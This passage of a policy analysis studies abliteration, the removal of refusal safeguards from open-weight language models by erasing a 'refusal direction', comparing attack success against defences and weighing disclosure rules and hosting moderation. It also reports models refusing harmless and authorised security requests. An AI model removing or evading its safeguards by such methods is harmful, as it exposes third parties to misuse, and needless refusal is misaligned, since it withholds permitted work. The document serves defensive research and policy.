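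| Defence | Success of standard erasure | Success of Heretic | Success of repeated erasure, worst round | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Decoy | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |

The repeated attack on the decoy defence targeted a version with more varied decoys. ReFAT almost completely stopped the attack used in its training, but did almost nothing against a tool that anyone can download. It also led to far more refusals of harmless prompts than Yu and colleagues had found, perhaps because the two teams tested different versions.

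Circuit Breakers and RepBend change how a model represents harmful material, without looking for the refusal direction. On this model, RepBend resisted both Heretic and repeated erasure better than the defences built on the finding, although it lowered the MMLU score by 3.7 points. Defenders could probably have had this much protection without the 2024 research. On Mistral-7B, however, standard erasure succeeded 81.0% of the time against RepBend and 0.0% of the time against the decoy defence. Muhamed and colleagues kept the success rate below 10% on all six main model families with about two minutes of computing per run, while the trained defences took between one and 15 hours. For a hosting site that wants to protect thousands of models, the time saved could matter more than a few points of robustness.

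*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, covering seven defences, five attacks and eight models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its score combines resistance to attack with the quality of the answers, so a defence can't score well by making the model incoherent. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models. AMRA's low harm scores overstated how well it worked. On Qwen2.5-7B it kept the average harm score between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 53% of the answers addressed the question.

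Brugere and colleagues' own defence, INSEP, came first on average. It trains the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, which leaves little for an attacker to find. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the harm score from 0.80 to 0.05 after standard abliteration and from 0.85 to 0.17 after Heretic, with almost no loss of knowledge and slightly more needless refusals. This is the most convincing result for a defence derived from the refusal-direction finding. But the attacks mostly looked for the direction using prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data, and Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who runs a new search for the best direction in the defended model. They also ran the competing defences at their default settings, and found that tuning could improve most defences considerably.

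Another defence, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), reduced the average success rate of erasure across four models to 2.5%, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the alternatives. Results like these may not last, because Heretic's current default method no longer looks for a direction, and Young points out that defences built to mislead that search may lose their value.

A more basic limit is that even a perfect defence against abliteration would leave people free to remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which was also very cheap by mid-2024. Such a defence can at most make attackers spend the effort that abliteration saved them. That might deter many hobbyists, but it wouldn't stop a criminal group with some skill and a little money. Muhamed and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues both treated fine-tuning as a separate threat and left it out of their tests.

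### Defences that don't need the finding

Some defences, such as TAR and SEAM, aim to resist fine-tuning, not abliteration, and do not use the refusal direction. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that refusals survive them. SEAM makes a model lose its general ability if somebody trains it on harmful material. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried abliteration on both in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

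On Llama-3.1-8B, SEAM kept harmful answers to 2% or less across three sets of requests. After abliteration, the model answered 73%, 96% and 93%. These figures overstate what a hobbyist would achieve, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 differently edited versions answered it, and a hobbyist who uploads a stripped model has to choose one. When Kuo and colleagues used other prompts to choose a single version, it answered 58%, 84% and 8%. TAR did better, with 26% on the first set, but the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what seems to be the same attack on the third set, so TAR's strength is unclear.

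This is a gain for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The study's other low-effort attack, which writes the start of the model's answer, raised SEAM's harmful answers by no more than nine percentage points. A tester without abliteration might have judged SEAM nearly secure. The gain is smaller for the field as a whole, since earlier work had already broken such defences with small changes to the fine-tuning attack. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the training, but this reduced the success of their attacks by only 10% to 20%.

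They conclude that a safeguard remains vulnerable if it suppresses harmful answers but leaves the harmful knowledge in place. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data avoids this problem. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. The models could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

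Filtering training data did not come from research on the refusal direction, since the fine-tuning papers of 2023 had already provided strong reasons to do it. It also works against only some dangers. A developer can leave out specialised virology without ruining a general assistant, but a model needs no rare knowledge to write harassment or a fraudulent email, and the programming skill used to find security flaws is also needed to fix them. Refusal still matters for those uses, so a defence that protects it might matter too.

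### Signs of adoption

A defence protects people only if developers use it, and a paper isn't evidence that they do. Yu worked on ReFAT as an intern at Meta with two of the company's researchers, so at least one major open-weight developer had the method by September 2024. That doesn't show that Meta trained any released Llama model with it. The INSEP team, at the bank JPMorgan Chase, released no defended models.

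Tests of released models offer indirect evidence of whether developers have widely adopted defences against abliteration. If they had, newer models should be harder to strip of safeguards. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that, after direction-based methods were applied, the newer model's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older model's. With Heretic's newer method, it was between 26 points lower and 34 points higher. Only one increase, for direction-based methods on OLMo, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

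Even that increase may not come from a deliberate defence. A change in the model's architecture can weaken the edit, and later layers can sometimes compensate for what the edit removes. The comparison can also depend on which requests are used to test the models. Direction-based removal looked harder on the newer Gemma model because of one set of requests for malicious code, but it looked easier on the public test sets.

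A more direct example is Z.ai, which held back GLM-5.3's weights to try to strengthen the model's protections before release. Abliteration still removed most of the model's refusals in Anthropic's test.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what the model could do. This tests how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, rather than how hard they are to remove. OpenAI could have run this test without the 2024 research, but abliteration makes a rough version easier for a small developer, who can remove a model's safeguards in an hour and see what it answers.

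A developer could provide much better evidence of adoption by running Heretic on a model before release and publishing the refusal rates with and without Heretic applied. The test would cost little for a model of ordinary size. A high refusal rate after Heretic could mislead people, because it would mean only that one tool had failed, so the developer should also report results for fine-tuning.

### A better understanding of refusal

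The case for counting the scientific gain as a benefit to defenders is stronger than the case for most of the defences, because the science helps explain attacks that existed before 2024. Yu and colleagues collected successful jailbreak prompts made by four quite different methods and measured how each method changed the model's internal activity. All four shifted that activity away from the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the refusal signal to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working, and they saw no loss in text quality.

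Different jailbreaks therefore seem to succeed partly by suppressing the same signal, which is why training a model to withstand the signal's removal also helps it resist jailbreak prompts. This explanation is incomplete, since some prompts still worked on the defended Llama model. They often did so by getting it to use Italian or heavy slang, which were rare in the ordinary English requests the team had used to find the direction.

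Joad and colleagues broke the models' activity into many separate features. They found a core set that many kinds of refusal share, along with more specialised features that shape how a refusal sounds. Editing a single direction hides this structure because it changes the shared and specialised features together.

It is hard to say how much of this depended on publication in April 2024. Researchers would probably have reached a similar understanding anyway, perhaps several months later, because so much closely related work was already under way. But an explanation can be useful as soon as other researchers read it, whereas a defence has to be deployed first.

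### Fewer needless refusals

Safety training makes models refuse some harmless requests, and ordinary users would benefit from a way to remove only those refusals. Erasing the main refusal direction is not selective enough. When Joad and colleagues did so, refusals of both harmless and harmful requests fell towards zero.

Muhamed and colleagues got better results with a separate direction, calculated from harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. Erasing it from their defended Llama model raised the share of harmless prompts it answered from 91.6% to 99.2%, compared with 94.8% for the original model. Resistance to standard erasure improved slightly, but Heretic's success rate rose from 18.0% to 22.3%. The method builds on 2024 work that removed false refusals by erasing one direction. This is a plausible benefit of the research on refusal directions, and it improves a model without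 removing its safeguards.

Security researchers have a particular complaint about refusals, since their legitimate work often resembles an attack. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) argue in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* that safety training doesn't distinguish between fields or levels of harm and so obstructs authorised security work. They tested 24 open models and report that abliteration can remove refusals in a single field. But a model that answers more questions isn't necessarily much more useful. In one experiment that Young cites, erasing a direction raised a model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the share of unsafe requests it complied with rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Security teams can also fine-tune a model for their own work instead of using abliteration.

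After an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, defenders turned to an open model because commercial models refused to analyse the attack code. The incident shows the value of a model that its users control and can run when a company's service refuses their requests, but it isn't evidence that the 2024 research helped defenders. Wide access to open models existed before that research and didn't depend on it. To credit the research, an analyst would have to show that the defenders needed an abliterated model and that neither an ordinary open model nor a fine-tuned one would have worked.

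### Awareness that safeguards are fragile

Publication may also have taught the public and policymakers not to rely on refusals in open models. But the fine-tuning papers of 2023 had already demonstrated that these refusals were unreliable, and Kapoor and colleagues mentioned this in their policy paper two months before the forum post. When OpenAI warned in 2025 that attackers could remove gpt-oss's refusals, it described fine-tuning.

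The 2024 finding probably made the point more memorable, since "one direction" is easier to explain than a training run. Someone linked to it in a forum discussion of California's AI bill within five days, but that doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A researcher could test for an effect by collecting policy documents about open models from 2023 to 2026 and recording what evidence they cite that safeguards are weak. If most cite the fine-tuning papers, policymakers would probably have known as much without the finding. If many cite only the refusal direction or abliteration, and recommend something different as a result, the case that the finding raised awareness would be much stronger.

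## Choosing a disclosure rule

Most of the estimates so far treat the April 2024 publication as one event, but the researchers could have released some parts of the work and withheld others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recommends comparing these options, because an insight, a piece of code and a finished tool each help different people.

### Five things a researcher can release

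The delays below are judgements based on the dates and costs given earlier. Each row assumes that the researchers release everything in the rows above it.

| Item | What withholding it would have delayed | Likely delay | Cost to science and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding that refusal depends largely on one direction | Abliteration in any form, and the defences that use the direction | A few months to a year, possibly longer for hobbyists | High |
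| The method for locating and erasing the direction | Use by people who couldn't work it out from the finding | Days or weeks for researchers, perhaps months for hobbyists | High, since other teams couldn't easily check the finding |
| Working code | Use by people who can run code but not write it from a paper | Days to a few weeks | Moderate, and lower if other teams can ask for it |
| An easy tool or tutorial | Use by people without specialist knowledge | Weeks for a tutorial, many months for an automated tool | Low for science, moderate for developers who want to test their models |
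| Stripped weights | Use by people who won't edit a model themselves | Hours or days for popular models, longer for huge or obscure ones | Very low |

Withholding the finding would have set interpretability research back the most. In his review of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda counts more than 400 citations of the paper and says it inspired some research inside every leading AI company. For a while, people he asked also often named it as what had drawn them to interpretability. Much of this would have happened anyway after a delay, so waiting six months would have lost only about six months of that activity.

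Publishing the finding but withholding the method is a poor rule. Readers who didn't know how to erase the direction would have had to take the result on trust, yet a capable reader could have worked out most of the method from the finding alone. Withholding the method would therefore have harmed science almost as much as withholding everything, while delaying the removal of safeguards for much less time.

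Code is easier to separate from the rest of a paper. When OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 models in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding the models back was futile. Abliteration is far easier to reproduce than GPT-2. But the students' work shows only what trained programmers can do, and many hobbyists would have waited for somebody else's code. Other researchers can check a result without public code if the authors share it privately. Volkov, for example, got abliterated weights directly from Arditi's team.

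An automated tool such as Heretic adds little to science and probably has the largest effect on the number of stripped models. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says people have used it to make more than 3,500 variants with 13 million downloads, according to the law firm Akerman's summary of a May 2026 *Financial Times* investigation. Weidmann also told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, a researcher who declines to upload a stripped version of a popular model delays access by only hours. The delay could be much longer for a model as large as GLM-5.3, which few people have the hardware to edit.

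Shevlane and Dafoe explain the pattern with a "Goldilocks zone". Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. For the 2024 finding, that zone contains people with some experience of editing models. A one-command tool extends it to almost anyone with a suitable computer, and a compressed model with its safeguards already removed extends it to people who only know how to install software.

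### A break-even rule

A researcher should withhold something if the harm avoided during the delay exceeds the defensive and scientific value lost. In symbols, withhold if

h × d > (g + v) × d + K

where h is the harm per month that release would add, g is the harm per month that it would help defenders prevent, and v is its monthly value to science. K is any one-off cost of withholding, such as the work of arranging private access for other teams. The delay d, in months, ends when somebody else releases an equivalent, whatever the researcher had planned.

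That last condition makes long embargoes less useful than they look. Suppose other people would make the discovery at random, after R months on average. An embargo planned for D months then produces an average delay of

d = R(1 − e^(−D/R))

If R is six months, a three-month embargo gives an average delay of 2.4 months and a 12-month embargo gives 5.2 months, so quadrupling the planned embargo only slightly more than doubles the delay.

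Both sets of numbers below are invented, and they give opposite answers.

| | A finding, where removal is already cheap | A one-command tool, for models that can find serious security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm, h | $20,000 a month | $500,000 a month |
| Harm that defenders would prevent, g | $15,000 a month | $50,000 a month |
| Scientific value, v | $30,000 a month | $10,000 a month |
| One-off cost of withholding, K | $10,000 | $100,000 |
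| Delay, d | 6 months | 4 months |
| Harm avoided by withholding | $120,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Value lost by withholding | $280,000 | $340,000 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

If K is zero, d cancels out of the inequality, so the length of the delay affects how much good or harm it does but not whether it is worthwhile. If K is positive, a delay is worthwhile only if it lasts at least K/(h − g − v) months, which is about a week for the tool. No delay would be long enough for the finding, because h is smaller than g + v.

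The decision to publish the finding is fairly sensitive to the estimate of added harm. It would reverse if that harm were about $47,000 a month instead of $20,000, and the invented but plausible inputs used earlier to trace harm gave answers that differed by a factor of 20. The decision to withhold the tool is less sensitive, since it would stay the same even if the added harm fell from $500,000 to $85,000 a month. The rule therefore can't settle every case on the available evidence, but it does suggest considering the tool first for withholding, because a tool has less scientific value than a finding and helps more people remove safeguards.

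The date matters too, because a short delay in 2024 would mainly have affected misuse of that year's weaker models. If the same discovery were first made in late 2026, h would be much larger, which might justify a delay that wasn't worth it in 2024.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to limiting d by what other researchers are about to publish. If every team publishes because another team soon will, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet all the research gets published. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do. On that view, the delay lasts until hobbyists or criminals make the discovery without published research, which could take much longer than waiting for a rival team. They would also reject the 2024 forum post's argument that the method added little to what was already public.

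The objection is right about future papers, and it addresses the problem of ten small steps that together make removal very cheap. It is less convincing about existing papers, because no norm adopted in April 2024 could have withdrawn the fine-tuning results of October 2023. Ignoring those results would have misdescribed the choice. One researcher also can't bind the rest of the field. A sensible compromise is to calculate d twice, once assuming that a single team withholds its work and once assuming that every team does. If the first result favours publishing and the second favours withholding, the case needs a shared norm, because one team's restraint will achieve very little.

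### The comparison with software security

People who find software flaws have argued about disclosure for decades. Stewart and Cross (2013) describe two camps. One wants to tell everybody at once, so that users can protect themselves and the vendor can't dismiss the problem. The other prefers to tell the vendor privately and wait for an update, because attackers can also use the details.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe their 2012 study of how attacks change after disclosure. They used records from 11 million Windows computers with Symantec's security software. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched old download records for each file's first appearance. A file that appeared before the flaw's disclosure was evidence of a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before the public knows about it. They found 18 such flaws,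 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days.

After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This measure counts variants of malicious files, and between 183 and 85,000 more of them appeared each day. Some were probably repackaged versions of the same attack, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. They also examined other flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and exploits for 42% of them appeared within 30 days.

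The figure of 100,000 is the top of a range, and it comes from flaws that attackers already considered worth exploiting. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites an estimate that attackers exploit about 15% of disclosed flaws, so the 42% presumably covers only exploited flaws. Attacks are also very uneven across flaws: in one sample of about 20 zero-day flaws, two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen. The study also has the same weakness as before-and-after comparisons of stripped models. Vendors may disclose a flaw because attacks on it are already increasing, in which case some of the later rise would have happened anyway.

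Even so, the study is good evidence that attackers read disclosures and act on them quickly. Most people on both sides of the software debate accept this, according to Bilge and Dumitras, but the two sides disagree about whether faster patching makes up for it. The answer also depends on how soon somebody else would find the flaw. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that this was largely unknown until researchers at RAND, a US research institute, obtained data on more than 200 secret flaws.

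The main benefit of disclosing a software vulnerability is that the vendor can fix it, often by writing a patch in weeks and sending it to most users automatically. Disclosing an abliteration method lacks this benefit because nobody can patch a released model in the hands of someone who wants its safeguards removed. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, disclosure is more dangerous when a weakness is fundamental to a system and when a fix is hard to spread, and both conditions apply to abliteration.

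They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main argument concerns social weaknesses. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. That argument has little to do with refusal. Their framework also leaves out the general benefits of science, so it can supply h and g but not v.

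One of their criteria, how easily people can turn knowledge of an attack into a defence, favours publishing the 2024 finding. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, but ReFAT defends a model by running the attack during training. Developers can use such defences on models they haven't released yet, which is the closest equivalent to a patch.

The first published defence came five months after the forum post, so the month or so of notice common in software would have been too short for developers to invent and test one in 2024. To help with Llama 3, notice would have had to begin before the finding was complete, because the model was already public by the time of the post. Developers in 2026 can use existing defences, including the decoy defence, which takes only minutes of computing. A few weeks' notice of a new attack might now be enough to try these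 defences against it, though they may all fail.

### Candidate norms

Open publication is the simplest norm. It gives defenders the full findings immediately, needs no administration and lets anyone check the result. It suits findings that add little to what attackers can already do, but it is hard to justify for items like Heretic that add convenience but little knowledge.

Under staged release, researchers publish the least dangerous parts first and the rest after a set period. OpenAI did this with GPT-2. The developers of Grover, a model built to generate fake news for study, published the code and initially gave the larger model only to researchers who asked by email. Researchers could have published the abliteration finding and method in April 2024 and the notebook three months later. The delay should end early if someone else publishes an equivalent, since waiting longer would inconvenience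 researchers without protecting anyone.

Advance notice means telling developers about a finding before telling the public. This takes little effort. Arditi and colleagues, for example, tested five families of models, so they would have had only a handful of developers to contact. But notice helps only if a developer is about to release a model and is willing to wait. It also gives the developer a reason to ask for more time, so the researcher should set the publication date before making contact.

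Researchers could also omit turnkey code, meaning code that works on a new model with almost no effort, while still publishing enough detail for a specialist to repeat the experiment. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without tools often prompts other people to build them, and the tutorial and Heretic are both examples of this. Omitting the notebook would therefore probably have caused a delay of weeks rather than the 19 months that passed before Heretic.

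Any of these rules can be combined with a stated uplift estimate. Researchers would write down who they expect the work to help, what those people could already do, how soon somebody else would publish it, and how unsure they are. In 2024, they might have predicted that hobbyists would make fewer than 100 abliterated models in the first year, because anyone who wanted to remove the safeguards would fine-tune instead. That number is invented, but the prediction matches Nanda's reasoning at the time, and a reader could have checked it a year later and found it wrong. The paper's actual wording, that the method "marginally lowers the bar", is too vague to check.

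For the April 2024 case, the break-even rule best supports giving developers short notice, then publishing the finding and method with an uplift estimate but temporarily withholding the notebook. The benefit would have been modest, since people could still remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

### What conferences and laboratories require in 2026

NeurIPS (2026), the machine-learning conference that published the 2024 paper, says that authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's procedure for responsible disclosure. It also says that anyone releasing a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. But every submission must include enough information to reproduce its results.

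Authors can meet the reproducibility requirement by describing their code instead of releasing it, which makes these rules easier to reconcile. A paper on removing safeguards could omit a code notebook, for example. The disclosure rule is harder to apply because it assumes that a system has an owner who can fix it, and no owner can fix every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that covers societal impact, but not to write a separate section on it, and the handbook contains no request for an estimate of uplift. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for serious violations.

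Timing is a bigger weakness. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled its main ethics review for 6 to 20 July, but it lets authors post preprints under their own names before review. A forum post published on 27 April would have been public for ten weeks before the ethics review began. The conference could still have punished the authors or asked for changes, but it couldn't have delayed the post's release.

ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, asks participants to minimise negative consequences and to consider whether people will use their results in socially responsible ways. This guidance leaves nearly all the judgement to authors and doesn't distinguish findings from tools.

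Laboratory policies tend to cover models rather than papers. When the *Financial Times* asked Meta about Heretic, the company declined to comment but pointed to its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, under which it won't publicly release a model that poses a "catastrophic" risk without measures to reduce it. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Neither response helps a researcher decide what to publish about somebody else's model. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, has a more relevant policy. Akerman reports that it permits source code that could be misused, on the grounds that such code has educational value and benefits the security community overall. That is a general judgement about security tools, and GitHub apparently doesn't require anyone to show that it holds for a particular tool.

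### Where people stand

Arditi told Stokel-Walker (2026), "I honestly feel a bit torn". The article, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (11 November), quotes him in a passage on whether Hugging Face should allow abliterated models, so the remark is evidence of mixed feelings about what people have done with the method, not necessarily of regret about the paper.

Weidmann sees much less of a problem. He told Stokel-Walker that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine", and he calls the safeguards "censorship". The word implies that the person running a model, not the company that trained it, should decide what it answers. This position is reasonable for the many harmless requests that models refuse, but weaker where the harm falls on someone other than the user, because that person has no say in how the model is set up.

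Security specialists worry more about distribution. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey calls Hugging Face's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sees a large difference between that and offering stripped models to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warns that people with any intentions can now get nearly the best available capabilities with no guardrails. His warning calls for some caution because his company sells protection against the attacks he fears, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 support his point about capability.

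Tech Against Terrorism makes the strongest case for concern. It argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that no provider can log its conversations or cut off access. This is its reply to sceptics, who often argue that terrorists prefer technology with those first three qualities and so will make little use of advanced AI. The organisation still supports publishing weights because it considers this valuable for privacy and for countries that will never build a leading model of their own.

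Woodward and Tech Against Terrorism object to people distributing weights with the safeguards removed, and to developers releasing models without checking how easily the safeguards come off. They clearly disagree with Weidmann on those questions, but neither complaint is an argument for having kept the 2024 finding secret.

### Testing models before release

Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of leading open-weight models to try removing its models' safeguards before release and to publish the result. If removal succeeds and the model is highly capable, the developer should consider a controlled release or none at all. In mid-2026 the organisation knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test.

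The test needs to influence a decision, because its result is usually predictable. Almost every open model that researchers have attacked with current methods has lost most of its refusals, so a developer who publishes a 90% compliance rate after removing the safeguards, then releases the weights anyway, has told users very little. It is more important to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 moved toward this by telling agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Such a review would be more realistic if it tested models with their safeguards removed.

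Pre-release tests have a large advantage over restraint in publishing because they cover every removal method the testers know about, including fine-tuning, whereas withholding a paper on abliteration affects only abliteration. They also leave the decision to the developer, who is the last person able to keep the weights private. But voluntary tests don't affect developers who decline to run them, and people who want a model with its safeguards removed can choose among many developers.

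### Moderating the largest accounts

Hosting platforms can act after release. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies on Hugging Face, and one of them alone had made 36%. The work of removing safeguards from models was spread much more widely among roughly 1,055 producers. Of these, 61% had uploaded a single model, and the top 22 accounted for only 31% of the originals. Acting against a few copiers would therefore reach many more files than acting against the same number of producers.

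Access might fall by much less than the number of copies. If half of all copies disappeared at random, a model with three copies would still have at least one 87.5% of the time. Other people could also make new copies, since compressing a model is routine and the largest copier already makes some copies in response to public requests. Access would fall most for obscure models with one copy, and for users who rely on finding a compressed version on the platform they already use.

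Accounts also differ in what else they upload. Stripped models make up 80% of the largest copier's uploads, but only 6% for another of the three. Banning the second account would mostly remove ordinary models, so moderators would have to work file by file.

Hugging Face already prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a general-purpose model without refusals doesn't clearly break that rule. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found other models without refusals from the same account still available in November, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. The company didn't explain the difference. Similarly, after Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*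 identified sexual deepfake models that broke the rules, the company removed some and left others.

When one site removes files, users can also upload them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Users would probably move stripped language models in the same way. Some people would not follow the models to a new site, so moderation would still have some benefit, though less than if the models had not moved.

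If platforms remove models for having words like "abliterated" in their names, uploaders will stop using those words, and the keyword searches behind every published count will miss more models each year. Platforms could limit this problem by keeping a private record of each model they remove, including its upload date, source model, safeguard-removal method and monthly downloads, and letting researchers study these records.
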